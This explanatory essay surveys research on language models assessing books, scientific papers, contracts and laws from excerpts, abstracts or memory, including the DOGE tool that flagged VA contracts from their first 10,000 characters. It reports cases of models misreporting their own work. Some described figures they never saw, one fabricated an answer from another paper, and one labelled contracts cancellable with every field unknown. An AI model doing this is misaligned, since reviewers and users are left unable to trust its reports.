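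A reviewer could ask a model with the whole novel in its context window to identify the dominant theme and explain how particular scenes contribute to it. BLOCKADE's programmer chose to ban explanations, and NarraTrue's excerpts suit a different question. Texas lawmakers have considered making scans compulsory. In *H.B. No. 4448*, a bill introduced in 2025, Hickland proposed requiring an automated AI review of library material by an approved company before districts buy it. Such a rule would supply the text, but a rating for sexual explicitness would not answer the "taken as a whole" question.

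### Asking for merit instead

Stroshane took the opposite approach and asked ChatGPT to summarize the educational merits of books on Patrick's list, such as *Crank* by Ellen Hopkins and *Let's Talk About It* by Erika Moen. The replies were favourable, and Stroshane presents them as a point-by-point rebuttal of the claim that these books don't belong in school libraries.

ChatGPT's replies can't support that conclusion. The prompts gave it a title and an author, as Mason City's did, though Stroshane's reference to AI's "online searching" suggests that some replies may have drawn on web pages about the books. The prompts were also worded as requests only to list each book's educational merits, which presupposes that it has some. ChatGPT could probably write a respectable paragraph on the educational merits of a nonexistent book, such as *The Ferry at Low Water*, by mentioning resilience and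 family bonds.

A fairer test would ask ChatGPT for each book's merits in one conversation and its harms in another, and would include some books that no school would want. If ChatGPT listed both merits and harms for every book, the lists wouldn't help a school decide what to keep. A tester could then supply the full texts and see whether the answers differed more between good and bad books.

The demonstration does support Stroshane's other claim, that the prompt shapes the response. ChatGPT's reply to Mason City in 2023 was that *Crank* contained a description of a sex act, and its reply to Stroshane in 2026 described the book's educational value. Both replies could be true, but a school that saw only one would have a badly incomplete picture, and the person who wrote the prompt would have decided which one it saw.

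Stroshane calls the merit prompt "an objective legal standard" and traces it to *Island Trees v. Pico*, the Supreme Court's 1982 case on school library removals. The words "taken as a whole" appear in that decision, but where the Court is quoting the students' complaint. There was also no majority opinion, so *Pico* supports a whole-work standard less well than *Miller* does. Four justices agreed, however, that school boards may not remove library books simply because they dislike the ideas in them, and a prompt built around "conservative values" is open to that objection.

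The post's advice is sounder than its demonstration. If AI finds no evidence of educational value, Stroshane recommends that trained educators and library workers with the full text decide. The same safeguard makes sense when AI does find merit, or when it reports a sex scene. Lubbock's school district left decisions to people when Patrick made the threat in August 2026. According to Burt (2026), in *As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries*, its trustees stood by a parent-led library council and the review system set up under state law. A council can still vote on a book its members haven't read, so it also needs a rule that someone reads the book first.

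## Do models review the paper or only its title and abstract?

Language models often give a scientific paper much the same score whether they read the full text or only the title and abstract. The score may agree with experts' views, but an abstract seldom reveals a mistake in the methods. The full text makes it possible to find such mistakes, although two models in a 2026 test still missed most of them.

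### Taking the paper away

In peer review, researchers assess a paper in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three automated review systems, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They first gave the systems an empty paper. AI Scientist and AgentReview detected that it was empty, but LLM Review produced a fluent review that praised the paper's "novel methodology" and its writing. LLM Review is prompted to comment under fixed headings, such as novelty and reasons for acceptance, and a model can fill these with phrases that suit almost any paper.

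Ye and colleagues then added text in stages. A separate model, trained on real reviews and their scores, converted each review into a rating from 1 to 10.

| Text supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Adding the abstract and introduction to the title produced between 77% and 94% of the rise seen with the whole paper. The rest of the paper, including the methods and results, added at most 0.23 points.

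These are averages, so they don't show that each paper kept the same rating. If the methods section raised half the ratings by a point and lowered the other half by a point, the average would stay the same. But Ye and colleagues noticed that LLM Review listed strengths and weaknesses in a similar tone whatever the paper's quality, which suggests that its ratings of whole papers were not very informative either.

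Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, compared the wording of answers instead. They gave GPT-4o different amounts of a paper on anonymity in decentralized computing and asked whether the paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. The model's answers were essentially the same whether it had the title and abstract, those plus the introduction, or the full paper. With only the title, it described a method for recognizing names in Chinese text, which it had taken from another paper in the same batch.

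This evidence comes from one paper and one published example, and the set-up favoured the result. An abstract normally answers a question about background and importance. The system also retrieved passages that matched each question, so the model may have received mainly the abstract even when the whole paper was available. The model gave the invented answer after the prompt had told it not to reply "I don't know".

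### Rating the idea and rating the paper

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Pre-review to Peer review*. Five open-weight models rated the ideas in 26,391 papers from the title, keywords and abstract, and also reviewed papers from the full text. The table gives the average distance between a model's rating and the human reviewers' rating of the paper, on a ten-point scale.

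| Model | Error from abstract | Error from full text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.84 | 3.38 |

The full text reduced the error slightly for four models and increased it for the fifth. It had a clearer effect on the models' stated confidence. With abstracts, confidence ranged from about 0.5 to 1. With full papers, it was nearly always above 0.7, even for ratings far from the human ones.

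Most of the error came from inflated scores. Given the full text, all nine models in that part of the study scored within about one point of the human reviewers on papers the humans rated 7 to 10, but 4.5 to 6.2 points too high on papers rated 0 to 3. A program that gave every paper an 8 without reading any of them would produce much the same pattern.

The error can also fall without any change to the text. When Akella and colleagues gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, instructions on how to use the scale and more room to reason, its average error on 339 papers dropped from 1.88 to 1.13, but they did not find that its judgments came closer to the human ones. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to how much of a paper a model used.

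### Planting errors in the full text

A planted error is a better test, because a model can find it only by examining the relevant part of the paper. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, write 9,900 reviews of 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Both models were trained before the submission deadline, so they could not have memorized the papers. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers and checked that a reader could detect each one. For example, an edit might change a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but leave 2.25 in the results.

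With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to check the abstract against the results, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. With the ordinary request, Pixtral found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08 (the usual limit is 0.05). A model can catch such an error by reading a single sentence. Neither model found any reversed trends, where the text said accuracy fell and the tables showed it rose.

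The scores also barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Both models, when given only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores but lowered the share of errors found. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models did not have, although the review form told them to write "not assessable" in that case. Models also describe missing images in tasks other than reviewing. Some of the reviews' descriptions may have paraphrased what the paper said about its figures, but they would still mislead an editor into thinking someone had looked at them.

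Both models were already behind the leading ones when Alharbi's study appeared, so a model in late 2026 can probably achieve higher detection rates.

### Whether a famous author helps

Authors' names and employers could influence a review through what the model remembers about them, just as a book's title can influence a verdict on the book. In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested this on 500 papers using LLM Review. With the original details, 36.8% of papers were rated 6 or higher. This share rose to 40.8% when they substituted leading universities, 41.6% with leading technology companies, and 41.2% with three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

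Those increases are small for a sample of this size. If each condition had used different papers, a difference of four or five points would be about one and a half standard errors. Reusing the same papers makes the comparison more precise, but all three increases share a baseline, so they are not independent confirmations.

Alharbi found that affiliation had no effect on the scores or on how many errors either model found. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, modest-sounding ones. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. But a model that gives nearly every paper about 7 has little room to favour anyone, and a model with more varied scores might still give higher scores to papers with a famous name attached.

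### Newer models and human reviewers

More recent models agree better with human reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for talks, which is a greater honor. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as the human reviewers, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. None of the models' scores distinguished talks from posters, although the human ratings did.

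Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that the choice of model made a large difference. Across 50 ICLR papers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, while the correlations for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 were close to zero. GPT-5 also raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns classed as essential and 12% of those classed as minor. Its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. After the researchers adjusted for the number of points in each review, GPT-5's coverage was about equal to a single human reviewer's.

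The second study is better evidence in one respect, because Fichtl and colleagues collected the original submissions before the revised ones appeared. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, revised after review, while the public copy of a rejected paper is the one that reviewers saw. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed the decisions from their PDFs, but if they used the public copies, the accepted papers had the benefit of revision.

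Neither study repeated its reviews using only the abstracts, so GPT-5's agreement with the human reviewers could depend on the whole paper or mostly on its first page.

### The case for the abstract

An abstract may be enough if it predicts a score as well as the full text does. It summarizes what the authors did and found, and a published paper has already passed peer review. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) suggests that the abstract contains the main information and claims, while the extra detail in a full text may interfere with current models' scoring.

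Much of the evidence comes from research on the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise that grades university research from one star to four for originality, significance and rigour. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used 58 articles that a department at the University of Sheffield had already rated internally. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, from the title and abstract and from fuller versions. The averaged scores correlated positively with the department's ratings for every model and version, and no version was consistently the best.

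The study covered only 58 articles, so it could have missed a real difference between inputs. It also compared averages of 30 scores, which are more informative than a single reply. When Gemini had the PDFs, it returned a 3 in 95% of its replies, so the department would have learned almost nothing from just one of them.

Earlier results are similar. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) found that giving ChatGPT the full text of physics papers did not change its agreement with reviewers on originality and significance. Agreement was worse with the full text on validity, where one would expect the methods to matter most. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) suggests that scoring from abstracts may partly resemble what the REF's human assessors do in some cases.

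*A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) describes the scores as guesses that can still support research evaluation, and Langfeldt and colleagues also call them guesses. A moderately accurate guess from each abstract may serve a university well if it needs to rank thousands of articles cheaply.

One weakness of scores based on abstracts is that authors control the wording. The 2026 study of novelty claims cites an analysis of over 99,000 articles in which, in many fields, complex language in the abstract was more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with expert ratings. When Li and colleagues added boastful sentences without any data to one paper's abstract and conclusion, its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. These averages come from five reviews of each version, and two of the boastful version's scores were no higher than the original's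 lowest.

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that giving models a paper's full text generally raised scores and changed which topics scored well, although other research had not shown that it made scores more accurate. The study suggests that models may treat long descriptions of complex methods as a sign of quality, whether or not the methods are good.

### Predicting a rating and finding a flaw

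The argument for scoring articles from their abstracts depends on what the scores are compared with. The REF does not publish grades for individual articles, so large studies use the average grade of the department that submitted them, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains. Suppose a department submits 50 articles, of which 49 deserve three stars and one deserves one star because it has a fatal flaw. The benchmark for all 50 is 2.96. A model that finds the flaw and gives that article one star is 1.96 points from the benchmark, so it appears less accurate than a model that misses the flaw and gives three stars, which is only 0.04 points away.

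Ratings of individual papers reduce this problem but do not remove it, because serious hidden flaws are presumably uncommon. Suppose that the abstract perfectly predicts the rating a paper would deserve if its methods were sound, and that these ratings have a standard deviation *s*. A share *q* of papers, unrelated to how good their abstracts look, have a hidden flaw that lowers the deserved rating by *d* points. The correlation between the abstract-based score and the deserved rating is then

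*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *d*² × *q* × (1 − *q*))

If *s* is 1.5 points, one paper in twenty is flawed, and a flaw subtracts 4 points, the correlation is 1.5 / √(2.25 + 0.76), or about 0.86. This is well above GPT-5's 0.62, even though the score would miss every flaw.

To find a flaw, a model needs the passage that contains it, and often a second passage to compare it with. A model that had only Alharbi's altered abstract, with its 2.5-fold speed-up, would have nothing to check the number against. An early experiment is consistent with this. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors in at least one of nine attempts. The six papers whose errors it missed all lacked the complete proof of the false claim, so the model could not look for the faulty step. Those errors may also have been harder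 to find for other reasons.

A model working from an abstract can also invent flaws, because an abstract, like a book review, can't show what the full text lacks. In one abstract-only review in the Sheffield study, GPT-4o said an article needed more detail on its sample size, participants and data coding, all of which the full article described.

Models can still report far too many errors when they have the full text. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. For GPT-OSS 120B, the share ranged from 58% in a humanities journal to 95%. When Thelwall checked some of the claims in 30 articles by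 hand, only two raised plausible problems that were too complex to settle. Others were wrong, or correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

A reviewer that reports an error in every paper would catch all the flawed ones but be useless to an editor. A fair test therefore needs sound papers as well as flawed ones, and should credit the model only when it identifies the actual mistake. Alharbi required a review to identify both where the planted error was and what was wrong, so a vague complaint about the methods would not count.

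### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Some facts about a paper are not in its text, such as whether a journal retracted (formally withdrew) it years after publication. Famous retracted papers are hard to judge from memory because the original claim often received wide coverage, some of it before the retraction.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted or corrected, or about which others had raised serious concerns. They gave GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each and asked it 30 times to rate the article's quality. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the articles, the average score was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

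Timing explains little of this, since only eight of the articles first drew serious concerns after the model's training data ended. The model could respond to a retraction when the notice was in its input. For two further articles, the researchers had unknowingly submitted a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the minimum.

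Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. A retracted claim is not necessarily false, so some of these answers may have been right. But ChatGPT endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although its only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the article in 2012. It was more careful with some health claims, including those about ivermectin and face masks for COVID-19. Thelwall told Retraction Watch, in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, that ChatGPT did not seem to be "designed to be aware of, or careful about, retracted information".

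In the 2026 study, Thelwall gave the three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known articles retracted before October 2023 and asked directly whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for 82% to 88% of them, often because the supplied text did not mention a retraction. The prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, which may have discouraged them from using memory, so the figures may understate how many retractions they could recall. Even correct answers often came with a wrong explanation. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated and irreproducible data, but the official notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

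Web access helps but doesn't solve the problem. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Each tool was given five tasks per article, from an overview of the topic to an explanation of the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight articles. Three tools made for researchers didn't complete all five correctly for any article. The marking was strict, and a tool got no credit for calling an article "heavily criticized" without saying it was retracted. The tools have probably changed since.

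Giving these models the full paper would not have revealed a retraction. A PDF saved before the retraction doesn't change, and the notice appears on the publisher's website and in databases such as Retraction Watch's. The text may not show the reason for the retraction either, because a paper based on invented data can describe its methods flawlessly. Some publishers, though, add "RETRACTED" to the title of the online version. Three such articles were in Thelwall's comparison set by chance, and when the models had the full text, they recognized the retraction in eight of nine replies.

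A retraction notice can't replace the paper, because journals also retract articles for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing consent from participants, and the findings may still hold. To judge what a retraction means for a particular claim, a reader has to compare the notice with the methods and results. Anyone who asks a model to assess a paper should therefore check the paper's current status first and supply any notice along with the full text. It is unclear how well a model would weigh the two together. In the two cases where GPT-4o mini gave almost the lowest possible score, the notice had replaced the abstract, so the model had no persuasive summary of the findings to weigh against it.

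## What goes wrong when contracts and laws are judged from memory or from an extract?

A language model that has only part of a contract tends to answer as if the missing part contained the clause usually found in such contracts. A model that answers a legal question from memory may apply a version of the law that doesn't govern the case. Both mistakes are hard to notice because the answer would have been right for another contract or another year.

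### How the usual clause replaces the actual one

One changed word in a contract can move a large sum from one party to the other, whereas someone who misremembers a sentence of a novel still knows the story. Most contracts are private, so a model's training data usually includes only the clauses they share with other contracts. Lawyers draft contracts from templates, so the model can predict fairly well what a typical contract contains, but not where a particular one differs.

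Suppose a bakery pays £2,000 a month for ordering software. Contracts of this kind often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, but the supplier's lawyer changed "twelve months" to "one month" in clause 14 of the bakery's contract. The software then fails in the week before Christmas, and the bakery loses £30,000.

A bakery owner uploads a contract with a supplier, but the software cuts it off after clause 10. When the owner asks how much the bakery can claim, the model replies that the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, which is £24,000. The real limit is £2,000. This is *standard-form substitution*, in which a model replaces the clause the parties signed with a common one.

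In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how well models guess a missing clause. They took three real contracts from court files, hid a clause in each, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes. With the rest of the contract, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose the right outcome 88% of the time. Practising lawyers chose it 59% of the time. With only the contract's title, the models were right 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from chance.

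The effect of removing the contract varied widely. It made no significant difference for a law firm's fee agreement or a contract to supply bottles, but for a musician's booking agreement, accuracy fell from over 90% to barely above chance. That agreement entitled the booking agency to its full commission even if the show never took place, and the models could not infer this from the title.

Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test, with the surrounding text supplied, on 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026. The models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses. They were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but only 59.8% when it reversed that rule. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because a model sorted the clauses into the two groups. The percentages imply that about four in five clauses followed the usual rule, which raised the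 overall score. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes and 61% for indemnification provisions, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses.

Asking a second model offers limited protection. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a common rule. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. The models also often gave the same wrong answer.

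Arbel and Hoffman see these results as good news for courts, which sometimes have to decide what the parties would have agreed about something they never wrote down. An informed guess may then be the best evidence available. But the bakery's clause was written down, so someone can look it up. People who review contracts also care most about unusual clauses, which the models guess least accurately. If an extract omits ten clauses that matter, a model with 87% accuracy per clause would guess all ten correctly only about a quarter of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

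When a clause is missing, the rest of the document can also mislead a model about what the clause said. In the bottle contract, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for unwanted stock at the current market price, or at the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly worked out that the customer had to pay, but they never gave the right price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section.

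An extract can also hide contradictions. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test built from deliberately altered contracts, includes terms defined inconsistently and sections with conflicting deadlines. A model given only one of the two sections can't detect the conflict.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the military, said it had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran, got the job of sorting them. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of an AI tool for the job the next day.

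The investigative news organization ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and published its findings that June. The tool worked as follows:

1. It passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to a model from OpenAI.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract number and total value.
3. In a second pass, again with only the first 10,000 characters, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.
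4. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts but did not give a full list. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the contracts the tool flagged had been cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a research project. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because VA staff and officials also reviewed contracts and the department did not explain its decisions.

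In a second article, ProPublica went through the prompts with experts in AI and government purchasing. Their comments make it possible to separate errors that the full text might have prevented from those it would not have.

Some errors probably came from missing information. In one case the model marked every field "not found" but still labeled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. This is standard-form substitution applied to a whole contract, and the model should have abstained instead. ProPublica doesn't say whether the description came after the point where the text was cut off, so the model may have had it and failed to extract it.

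Missing text could also make the tool flag too few contracts. The prompt included an instruction to cancel work related to diversity, equity and inclusion, yet the model flagged very few contracts for that reason. Purchasing experts said that such details rarely appear in a contract's first pages.

Vague instructions caused other errors. The model was instructed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but the prompt did not specify what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model flagged several internet service contracts because it classed them as too far removed from patients. It had correctly identified what the contracts were for, so supplying the remaining pages would not have helped. Another instruction was to distinguish between two types of service, but it did not specify which type to keep, and the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts.

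A complete contract would not have contained all the necessary facts either. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as easy for VA staff to take over. A contract would not show whether the department had enough staff to do so, and it had a hiring freeze at the time. The prompt also asked whether prices were reasonable, which requires knowing what similar services cost. Lavingia and his colleagues had revised the instructions after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

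The values were also inflated because the model sometimes received an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Accurate values were already available in public databases such as USASpending, so the tool did not need a model for this step.

The experts also blamed the age of the models. Lavingia said he had to use an older one because the VA already had a contract for it. According to ProPublica, OpenAI had models that could accept more than 50 times as much text. A different model might have made it unnecessary to shorten the contract text, but it would still have had to follow the same instructions.

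Lavingia admitted that the tool had made mistakes and cited a lack of time and proper tools. He said VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and that no contract was ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times. He also said the department would not cancel services for veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

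Human reviewers with the full contracts and enough time could have caught many of these errors. Before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether later reviews were more careful. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he discussed the work with a magazine. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, ProPublica's reporting led Senate Democrats to call for a federal investigation.

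### Legal questions without the law

Laws and court decisions are public, so a model is more likely to remember them than a private contract, but early tests found that models remembered them poorly. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to recite 530 sections of US federal law. It reproduced none of them exactly, but it always wrote something in the style of a statute, sometimes with the gist of the wrong section.

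They also gave GPT-3 100 simple tax cases and asked whether a conclusion followed from the law in each. With a plain request, it got 71 right when it had the relevant section and 38 when it did not. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50. But when the prompt included ten worked examples, GPT-3 got 57 right with or without the section.

Memory could still have helped with the 71 correct answers, so the researchers invented statutes full of made-up words. One defined a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or "parkinse", with each of those terms defined in a separate subsection. A model can answer questions about such a statute only from the text. GPT-3 got 78% right on the simplest statutes, where guessing would give 50%. With two worked examples it got 100%, but still only 81% on longer statutes. GPT-3 therefore had trouble both remembering laws and applying them. Current models would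 probably find these exercises easy.

Models also make errors about court decisions when they don't have the text. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about a random sample of federal cases, giving them names and citations but not the opinions. On questions with checkable answers, such as which judge wrote the opinion, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled, the models often gave a year, although Llama 2 usually rejected the premise.

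More recent studies still find a large benefit from supplying the law. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on yes-or-no questions about housing law across the United States. Its accuracy rose from about 48% with no legal text to 71.7% with statutes found by a search system. But it reached 68.5% when the researchers replaced the statutes with another model's reasoning about which rules were likely to apply. Most of the gain may therefore have come from setting out a plausible rule before answering, whether or not it was the actual law. The search system also missed some relevant statutes, so the result may understate the benefit of supplying the right ones.

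Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, trained a small model to answer questions about Canadian statutes and quote the wording it relied on. When the model had the statute, 19.5% of its quotations could not be traced to the text. Without it, the figure was 83.2%.

The same model without this extra training produced 57 quotations when it was given the statutes and 184 when it was not. Only about 3% of those 184 were traceable. A leading model would probably invent fewer, but the result shows that legal quotations aren't evidence that a model was given the text of the law.

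### The right law from the wrong year

A model can recall a law accurately and still give the wrong answer because the law has changed. Tenants in Germany used to have to object to an eviction notice in a signed letter, but since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this change in a question about a tenant who emailed an objection in February 2025. A model that learned only the earlier rule will answer that the objection is invalid.

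A model can also make the opposite mistake. Another question concerns an auditor whose careless work in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The law then limited the auditor's liability to €1 million, but the limit for such companies is now €1.5 million. A model that applies the current limit will give the wrong answer, that the company can recover the whole loss.

Prior and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake, using questions that a model wrote and legal experts checked. They compared answers from memory with answers using web search and answers from a system that supplied provisions in force on the relevant date. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome for questions that depend on a single provision.

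| Model | Which law governs | From memory | With web search | With dated provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than its training data | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training data | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | An earlier version | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier version | 35.4% | 63.7% | 81.4% |

Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so ChatGPT-5.1 could get some right by guessing, and even 40% overstates what it knew. None of its 115 answers from memory had fully correct reasoning. The prompt gave it a set phrase for declining when it lacked information, but it never used it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

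Web search considerably improved the answers of both Claude models but made ChatGPT-5.2's slightly worse. With search, the models did significantly better on questions about recent periods than on questions about older ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a law.

A model that knows both the old and new versions of a law can still apply the wrong one. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from Chinese court judgments dated 2022 to 2024, and asked which provisions applied. A new Civil Code had by then replaced several older laws, but courts still applied the older laws to many earlier events, such as a loan guarantee signed in 2016. Every model scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when an older law did.

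The models identified which version of the law a given provision came from with 88% to 100% accuracy, and they also did well on questions about when each version applies. Hints about the timing of the law raised GPT-5.4's score on the older cases from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 20%. The main problem was therefore selecting the right version for the facts, and a user can't solve it by checking that the model knows the law's history.

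Supplying the original law together with its amendments may not solve the problem, because someone still has to combine them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models merged amendments into statutes. Their output exactly matched the correct text in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. A mismatch may be harmless, but it can also change a deadline or an amount. The same problem arises when parties amend a contract by letter. If the bakery and its supplier later agreed to raise the liability limit, the signed contract alone would give the wrong figure.

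### Where memory is good enough

Recall works best for legal texts that many people have copied and discussed. Dahl and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested gave false answers much less often about the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. A current model can probably explain a landmark ruling well without being given the opinion. It should also be able to recall the main terms of standard open-source software licences.

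A model can confuse versions of even a well-known document. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used software licence, has several. Under version 2, someone who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to distribute the software. Version 3 restores that right if the person fixes a first violation within 30 days of being notified. A developer who asks a model about GPL violations without specifying a version could get an accurate account of the wrong one. Projects can also add their own conditions to a standard licence, and a model that has only the licence's name will miss them.

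For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* required American courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, until the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024. A model trained before then could summarize *Chevron* accurately and still misstate current law. As with a retracted paper, giving the model the original 1984 opinion would not correct the mistake.

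## Which wins when the supplied text contradicts what the model remembers?

A language model usually follows a supplied passage that contradicts what it remembers, provided the passage reads naturally and nothing else in the conversation supports the remembered answer. It relies on memory more often if it has already answered the question, especially when the fact is well known. Almost all the evidence concerns facts that fit in one sentence, and it applies only partly to judgments of whole books.

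### How two experiments came to disagree

To study a context-memory conflict, researchers find a question the model can answer, supply a passage that gives a different answer, and ask again. They then count how often the model returns to its original answer. The usual measure is the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the passage)

The ratio excludes replies that match neither answer. If a model gives the remembered answer 20 times in 100, the passage's answer 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%, even though the model failed to follow the passage half the time.

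Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in the passages they gave to T5, an early model. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, T5 still answered "Germany". They had trained the model further on one of two sets of questions, and they counted only questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

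What the models remembered in this experiment came largely from the question sets they were trained on. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that training. Larger T5 models relied more on memory.

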